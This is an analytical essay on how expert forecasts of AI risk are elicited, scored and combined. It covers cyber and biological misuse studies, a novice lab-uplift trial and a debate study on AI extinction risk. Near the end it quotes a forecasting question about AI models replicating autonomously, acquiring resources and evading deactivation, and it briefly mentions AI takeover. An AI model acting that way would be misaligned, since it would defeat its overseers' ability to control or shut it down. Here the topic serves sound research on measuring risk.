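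That is fairly strong evidence, but almost all of it comes from people who use and promote the classical model. It also seems to conflict with a well-known finding in economic forecasting that simple averages often beat sophisticated weights. *Forecast combinations* reports that most explanations attribute this to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. If the forecasters are about equally good, the ideal weights are nearly equal, and estimating them adds noise for little gain. When experts differ as much as Dana and Erik, the gain from weighting can be much larger than the noise. So performance weights are most useful for panels with big differences in calibration and enough good seed questions to reveal them.

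LEAP, the AI Impacts surveys and MIT's Delphi study don't use performance weights, though LEAP does weight its experts to correct for the mix of professions on the panel. The work involved may be part of the reason. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, calls the method "fairly demanding", and a panel of hundreds would make it more so. But LEAP already scores forecasts to award prizes for accuracy, so it could calculate performance weights as its questions resolve. Readers could then see whether the best-calibrated experts expect faster or slower progress than the rest.

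### Recording ignorance separately

All these rules assume that an expert can express her view as a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability does not separate randomness from ignorance.

He illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one in three of the faces you have seen has a star. But you have evidence for a star on only one face out of six, and if all the unseen faces had stars, the chance would be 4/6.

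Lohn would record what you know as a confidence triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't and I is ignorance, and they add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two other quantities follow from it:

- Belief, the strength of the evidence for the event, is C. Here it is 1/6.
- Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against, is 1 − N, or C + I. Here it is 4/6.

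To get back to a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C / (C + N), which is 1/3 for the die.

He applies this to an answer of 25%, the concerned group's estimate before its debate with the sceptics. One triplet that gives 25% is [0.25, 0.75, 0]. An expert with this triplet thinks she knows everything relevant, and her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. Another is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which belongs to an expert who has almost no evidence either way. Her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker might commission research after hearing from the second expert but see little point in it after hearing from the first.

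The second triplet yields 25% only because Lohn's formula divides the unknown 99.6% of the evidence in the same proportion as the known 0.4%. Splitting the unknown part equally between the two outcomes, as people often do when they know nothing, gives about 50%. For the die, an equal split gives 5/12, or 42%, compared with 33% from Lohn's formula.

### Combining triplets

Lohn combines independent experts by multiplying each part of one triplet by each part of the other. If the first expert has [C₁, N₁, I₁] and the second has [C₂, N₂, I₂], then:

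- support for the event is C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂
- support against it is N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂
- shared ignorance is I₁I₂
- conflict, where one expert is certain of what the other rules out, is K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

The result needs to be a triplet, so the conflict, K, can't remain as a fourth quantity. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the other three quantities by 1 − K so that they again add up to 1. Yager's rule adds it to the ignorance.

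Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, certainty that there will be no catastrophe, or a mixture of the two. Lohn gets the mixture by treating each expert as only 30% reliable.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
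| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| A mixture | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| A mixture | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The analyst's decision about the remainder changes Belief roughly eightfold or more, so organisers shouldn't make that decision for the experts. Lohn advises still asking for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

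Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, and the results can be absurd if they don't. Suppose ten experts have read the same report and all say 20%. If the remainder is certainty against, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about one in a million. If it is ignorance, the Belief is 0.89. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a close relative of the geometric mean of odds, which would leave all ten at 20%. (He says that this method has external Bayesianity, but describes it as not depending on the order in which the experts are combined. In the comparison he gives, plain averaging doesn't depend on the order either.)

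Dempster's rule is well known to produce strange results when experts strongly disagree. Lohn acknowledges these "paradoxical outcomes" and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose two investigators ask what caused an AI-related disaster. The first is 99% certain that it was misuse and gives 1% to a software fault. The second is 99% certain that the system was pursuing its own goals and also gives 1% to a software fault. The fault is the only cause that neither has ruled out, so Dempster's rule assigns it a probability of 100%, although both investigators thought it very unlikely.

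Defenders of the rule can reply that the investigators were wrong to leave no room for ignorance. If each had assigned 10% to ignorance and scaled down the rest, the rule would give only about 1% to the fault and about 47% each to misuse and the system's own goals. This is a good reply, but it depends on experts admitting ignorance, which overconfident experts may not do.

Disagreement can also disappear when there are only two outcomes. If one expert is 99% certain of a catastrophe and another is 99% certain there won't be one, Dempster's rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Someone who knew the outcome depended on a coin toss would have the same triplet. Yager's rule gives about [0.01, 0.01, 0.98], which at least shows that something is unresolved, but it can't distinguish experts who contradict each other from experts who know nothing. Its results also depend on the order in which the analyst adds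 the experts. If a third expert with [0.2, 0.8, 0] joins the two in Lohn's example who are certain about the remainder, their combined Belief is 0.064 if she is added last, but 0.054 if the analyst first combines her with Lohn's 20% expert.

Lohn accepts that these varied and sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility could be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. Their accuracy would also be hard to test. We can check an expert's 20% forecasts against how often the events happen, but a Belief of 0.001 with a Plausibility of 0.997 fits almost any outcome. For now, the triplets are probably more useful for showing what each expert claims to know than for combining those claims into another single figure.

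## Estimating the risk of AI misuse

MIT's Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, but someone who thinks this is too high can't tell which part of the experts' reasoning to dispute. The experts may have expected more attackers, more skilful ones, or the same attackers doing more damage. Analysts can identify these differences by breaking misuse into factors and asking experts about each one.

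### Four factors and their errors

For one kind of attack, a common formula is:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

AI can change each factor differently. People who previously lacked the skills may start attacking, and existing groups may prepare their attacks faster. Attackers may also get past a step where they used to fail, or find richer victims.

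Suppose ten criminal groups each attack five companies a year. One attack in ten succeeds and costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is 10 × 5 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $5 million a year. The table shows the expected harm if AI increases every factor modestly, and the estimate an analyst would reach if she overestimated each of the new values by 30%.

| Factor | Without AI | Uplift | With AI | Overestimated by 30% |
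|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 1.2 | 12 | 15.6 |
| Attempts per attacker | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.75 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 1.3 | 13% | 16.9% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | 1.1 | $1.1 million | $1.43 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $5 million | 2.6 | $12.9 million | $36.8 million |

None of the four uplifts is larger than 1.5, but together they multiply the harm by about 2.6. Errors multiply in the same way, so four overestimates of 30% make the total nearly 2.9 (1.3⁴) times its true value. The analyst would then estimate the harm due to AI at $31.8 million, four times the true figure of $7.9 million. If she had underestimated every factor by 30%, she would have got a total of $3.1 million and concluded that AI makes companies safer.

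Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With two factors 30% too high and two 30% too low, the total would be $10.7 million, which is fairly close. But an expert who overrates AI's usefulness to criminals will probably overrate it for all four factors, so splitting the question doesn't protect against that kind of mistake.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that smaller questions are easier to answer because experts have less to keep in mind at once. Different specialists can also answer different questions. A police analyst may know how many ransomware gangs are active, while someone who helps victims recover from attacks knows where the attacks tend to fail. Once the risk modelers have all the estimates, they can see which one contributes most to the uncertainty and research that first.

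Splitting a question into narrower ones also has drawbacks. An expert who judges whether a group will get into a network can draw on her experience of how such attempts turn out, without knowing every route the attackers might take. If the analysts list the routes for her, they will miss some. Experts who answer narrow questions may also imagine different attacks, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that any of them had in mind.

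The factors also influence one another. More criminals will attempt an attack that is likely to work, but Murray and colleagues don't model this link. Suppose 5 and 15 groups are equally likely, and so are success rates of 5% and 15%. The expected harm in the example without AI is still $5 million if the two factors are unrelated, but it rises to $6.25 million if the higher number of groups always goes with the higher success rate.

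Analysts usually break the chance of success down further by estimating a probability for each step of an attack, assuming that the attackers completed the one before. An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time works 33% of the time. If AI raised each step to 90%, the attack would work 59% of the time. An expert might think the change from 80% to 90% is minor and be surprised by the result.

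Even the harm without AI can be very uncertain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula but combine attackers and attempts into a single volume of attacks. They start from worldwide cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra 10% due to AI could mean $10 billion or $100 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs to their cyber calculation themselves, as illustrations, and say that a mature version should replace them with expert estimates and data on real attacks.

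### The SaferAI study

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published such an elicitation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of these, in which criminals break into small businesses and demand a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

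The researchers had little direct evidence of how much AI helps criminals, so they used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, the experts saw about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the factor's value if criminals had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve that task but no harder ones.

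With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to give up to fifty sets of estimates and explain their reasons. The researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. They followed the IDEA protocol and used the four-step interval question, and superforecasters ran the discussion in an online workshop.

With this approach, experts don't have to predict when AI will reach a given level. When a company releases a new model, anyone can look up its benchmark score and find the estimates that go with it. But experts still have to judge what solving a puzzle implies about committing a crime. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can talk an employee into giving away a password, for example. And once AI systems can solve every task, the scores can't show further progress.

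Murray and colleagues found that the experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. As the tasks became harder, the spread of answers grew for quantities but stayed about the same for probabilities.

Some of this is probably real uncertainty about what very capable AI would mean for crime. But the researchers point out that it could also come from the scale, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Two experts who think a step already works 70% of the time can't differ much about how far AI will raise that figure, but they could easily differ tenfold about the number of attackers. The smaller spread in the probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts knew more about them.

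The experts also varied in how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and her distance from the group's average. It was 0.38 on average, but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts apparently gave little weight to the possibility that their colleagues were right. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, which she seems to have overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, which may have been a considered view or a sign of fatigue.

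To calculate the total, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids combining one person's imagined attack with another's. The resulting distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean lay above the middle half of the results, so a few very high values had a large effect on the headline figure.

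The models also assume that criminals can get round an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The organisers tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, after falsifying three of them and the reasons behind them. He objected to all three. Other organisers could copy this clever check, but it involved only one person and familiar kinds of attack. It doesn't show whether he could have spotted a bad estimate of how much a future AI system would add to the risk.

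### Experts simulated by language models

For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues replaced the human panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. They also ran this procedure on the ransomware model, where they could compare the results with the human estimates.

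The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined into a total. If the simulated experts' estimates were 55% lower for each of the three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage), the human total would be about eleven times higher. Murray and colleagues found that the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the simulated ones.

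The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. They were less consistent from task to task, and sometimes estimated a smaller uplift from a more capable AI system, even though the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. The humans became more uncertain as the imagined systems became more capable, but the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

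These habits explain some of the study's odder results. In two of the nine risk models, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce the total risk, partly because the language model predicted that clumsy AI tools would hinder attackers. The language model also often took a wide, lopsided range for attacks without AI and replaced it with a narrow, symmetrical one. This cut off the extreme values and lowered the mean, even when the language model estimated that AI made little difference.

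A language model simulating an expert was trained on far more incident reports than any one person has read, and fatigue doesn't affect its answers. It may also have picked up patterns from those reports that no expert has put into words. But Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish very little and that victims often keep break-ins quiet to protect their reputations. An expert who has worked on unreported cases therefore knows things that probably weren't in the model's training data. Telling the model that it is an experienced penetration tester may change what it focuses on, but doesn't give it that experience.

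For the same reason, five simulated experts don't provide five independent opinions. They all come from one model with one set of training data. Murray and colleagues let the simulated experts revise their answers in a second round, but this didn't noticeably improve the estimates, which makes sense if none of them had information the others lacked.

Their close agreement is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. The model's lower estimates could still be better than the human ones, because nobody knows the true values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They suggest recording predictions before a controlled experiment on how much AI helps people, then comparing the predictions with the outcome. Biology researchers have already done this with human forecasters.

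### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

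Most participants didn't expect AI to do this well on the test until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasting this required knowledge of both biology and the latest AI systems, and people who follow one field closely may be well behind on the other.

A conditional estimate is a guess about how one would react to news, and people may react differently when it arrives, so the experts' estimate may not have risen to 1.5%. When the institute asked a similar question in another survey, no earlier than August 2025, the median was again 0.3%. That survey had a different mix of respondents, though, and some may have been counting on new safeguards. Describing a development and asking how much it would raise the risk may also suggest to people that it should raise it.

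The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered a world in which AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase of 0.5 percentage points gives about two million deaths per epidemic, twenty times the institute's threshold. His percentages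 are lower than the institute's, but comparing them directly is misleading because his refer to a much narrower cause and, on average, a far deadlier event. Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence on biological misuse too thin to support any numerical threshold for AI companies.

### Does laboratory skill limit misuse?

The conditional estimate of 1.5% depends on a link between answering questions about experiments and carrying them out. Many people doubt that this link is strong, because laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge. Biologists learn to handle samples without contaminating them, and to see when something has gone wrong, largely by working beside people who already can. Some of this is what Collins calls somatic knowledge, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made the related point that information alone harms no one until someone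 does the physical work. The evidence available in December 2024, when it appeared, suggested that language models added little to what an attacker could find online.

This argument claims both that very few novices could do the laboratory work and that AI can't do much to help them, but the first claim doesn't imply the second. If only 1% of novices would succeed alone, AI could still raise that to 5%. The risk would then be five times as high, although 95% would still fail.

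### The novice trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested both claims in a trial published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use both, including the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

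Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. These results leave the effect of AI very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

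Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. Using this model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This suggests a modest benefit, although there may be no benefit at all.

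The results partly support the claim that few novices could do the work, since about 94% of the participants failed to complete the core sequence. But one of its tasks, growing cells, was much easier than Hong and colleagues had expected, and 55% of the participants with only the internet managed it. Growing cells requires careful technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so watching someone else do the work may replace some of the mentoring.

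On a harder task, the language models often gave incorrect technical information, and novices were poorly placed to spot the errors. At least some of the difficulty therefore came from bad advice. Later models that make fewer mistakes could reduce that part of the difficulty, even if they teach no manual skill.

AI helps novices far more on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. It describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

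The participants in the laboratory trial had access to o3, which had matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test and so met the condition for the experts' 1.5% estimate. Yet o3 and the other models gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core sequence. The experts may therefore have given the test too much weight, at least if they were thinking of novices. The trial provides little evidence of how much o3 could help a trained biologist, who would ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes.

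### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians for the share of novices who would complete the core sequence:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
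| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest off. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it was to learn, or had in mind the motivated students they usually teach. The superforecasters came closest, although they still expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were so small that none of these differences was statistically significant, and a single trial can't establish that superforecasters are generally better at such questions.

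The virologists also estimated uplift more accurately than the table first suggests. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. They mainly misjudged what novices could do without AI. If they had estimated only the final risk, nobody could have told whether the error came from that baseline or from the uplift.

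After the trial results came in, Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again, and 65 responded. On the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, which Parry and colleagues describe as growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

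The forecasters treated novices' laboratory skill as only one part of the risk. They also considered a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak's probability roughly doubled, to 0.7%, although the success rate was five times as high with AI. The smaller increase in risk is reasonable because the question included accidental releases from laboratories, which don't depend on novices' skill, and because an attacker would also need a motive, materials and somewhere to work.

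### What the trial leaves open

The trial could understate the danger from AI. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Someone determined to cause harm might practise for months or use tools that other people had built around the models. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have had more than a year to improve on them.

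The trial could also overstate the danger, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect. He adds that this one directly addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Measuring how much AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder.

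He proposes running such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but he thinks finding people able to run the trials is a bigger obstacle than the money. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with language models would complete the core sequence if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would probably detect a jump to 25% but would be too small to tell 7% from 11%.

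## Finding what divides experts on long-term AI risk

The people who forecast the novice trial could compare their numbers with the result within months, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough for the check to be useful. To learn why experts disagree about the distant future, organisers have to let them argue and see what changes their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats. In the first of four stages, everyone forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. The institute paid people for accuracy and for persuading others.

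AI experts and superforecasters reached very little agreement about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. They were closer on the near future. The experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but both dates proved too late.

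Some readers blamed the tournament itself. One suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics couldn't make up for that. One participant complained that discussion in the teams had dwindled, and another hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023.

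### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring them closer. The institute recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find the concerned group, it first took recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025.

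"Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems run the world but billions of people survive wouldn't count.

Over eight weeks, participants wrote forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for questions that might settle their disagreement. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved:

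| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The final medians are the two estimates that gave anything from 1.7% to 10.1% when pooled by different rules. Even the small convergence owes little to persuasion. The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would presumably have noticed without the study. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, which lowered the estimate without making the forecast much more optimistic.

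We shouldn't treat either median as the view of experts in general. The institute recruited people it expected to disagree, aiming for estimates under 1% in one camp and over 10% in the other, though the lowest starting estimate in the concerned camp was 4%. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts typically gave 5%, which falls between those targets. People who have settled at one end of a debate may also be less likely to change their minds than people in the middle.

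Participants in adversarial collaborations often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers questioned reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said, in effect, that it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap between the camps. The two sides might not have understood each other, might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, might have disagreed about the long run, or might see the world differently in ways that go well beyond AI.

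### Did the camps understand each other?

The evidence counts against the first explanation. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and each camp's summary of the other's case closely matched the other camp's own.

For example, both camps reported that the sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong in turn, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory with little evidence behind it. Both also reported that the concerned participants thought that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend), and that competition would make companies careless.

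The exercise tested the sceptics' understanding more thoroughly. The institute gave them a series of essays on AI risk and arranged three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no comparable readings or sessions on scepticism for the other side.

Being able to list an argument is also only weak evidence of understanding it, and some participants said that the other camp misunderstood them. But if a lack of exposure had been the main problem, 80 hours should have moved the sceptics by more than 0.02 percentage points.

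### How to score a crux

To test the second explanation, the institute looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk. It wanted questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 forecasting questions.

The answer to a good crux must matter to the forecaster, and she must be unsure what it will be. An AI system that killed a million people next year would alarm almost anyone, but a forecaster who gives this a one-in-a-billion chance can expect to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happens.

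Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example. A concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates average out to her present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A participant's estimates of the risk with and without the crux, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to her current estimate, here 25%. If she expected her estimate to fall on average, she would already have reason to lower it. To save time, the organisers asked only for the chance of the crux and the risk if it happened, then used this rule to calculate the risk if it didn't happen as (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8. The drawback is that the participant never gave that number herself, and any carelessness in her other answers affects it.

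The score, called value of information, measures how much of her uncertainty the crux would remove on average. It uses a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The published scores match a calculation based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. For the invented participant:

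1. Her uncertainty now, at 25%, is 0.562.
2. If the crux happens, it falls to 0.232. If it doesn't, it rises to 0.608, because 29.7% is closer to 50%.
3. The average is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608, or about 0.533.
4. The crux therefore removes 0.029 on average, about 5% of the original 0.562.

Resolving this crux would remove about a twentieth of the experts' disagreement, whereas knowing for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe would remove all of it.

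Many plausible questions are useless because their answers would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public collection of the study's data and code, gives the example of a sceptic called Eve (all the names are pseudonyms). She puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people by 2030 at 15%. She would still put the risk of catastrophe at 3% after such an attack, so the question of whether one will happen scores zero.

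### What would change each camp's mind

The table gives both camps' median answers for six of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not average out as one person's answers would.

| By 2030 | Sceptics' chance | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no | Concerned chance | Concerned risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
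| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
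| US economic growth averages at least 4% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either way, these cruxes are unsatisfying because they show whom each camp trusts but not what those people would have to discover to change their minds.

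Apart from that, the two lists of top cruxes had nothing in common. The concerned participants cared about progress on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop weapons capable of killing everybody, or whether an AI system would swing an election by itself. Some popular topics of debate, such as faster economic growth and compulsory safety testing, would not have changed the median person's view in either camp.

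No single question explained much of the gap. The median concerned participant's best crux was only 5% as informative as knowing the eventual outcome, and the median sceptic's was 10%. Those figures probably overstate how informative the cruxes were, because the highest of 33 quick guesses will be high partly by chance.

A sceptic's current estimate also mathematically limits how far she can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't believe she has more than a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 1% by 2030, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The organisers didn't ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together, so the combined effect could be larger than any of these scores suggests.

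The answers were also not very stable. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on four, two of which had also appeared in a ten-minute version. On dangerous autonomous abilities, the concerned participants' median was 40% in the short version and 25% in the long one. In the short version, they said that two AI-caused incidents with large and growing death tolls would raise their median risk to 37%. In the long version, they said the incidents would lower it to 17%. The wording may have differed a little, and such incidents could reduce the risk by provoking a strong response. Still, the ten-minute scores are rough if an hour's thought can reverse the direction of an update.

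### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to two people without bringing their views closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would be expected to narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs. For 49 of them, the best question was some version of the one about dangerous autonomous abilities.

The question is whether, by 31 December 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a project with similar aims will conclude that state-of-the-art AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources", and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

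The middle-ranking pair on this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To calculate the expected gap, the organisers needed a single probability for the crux, so they took the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point less than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

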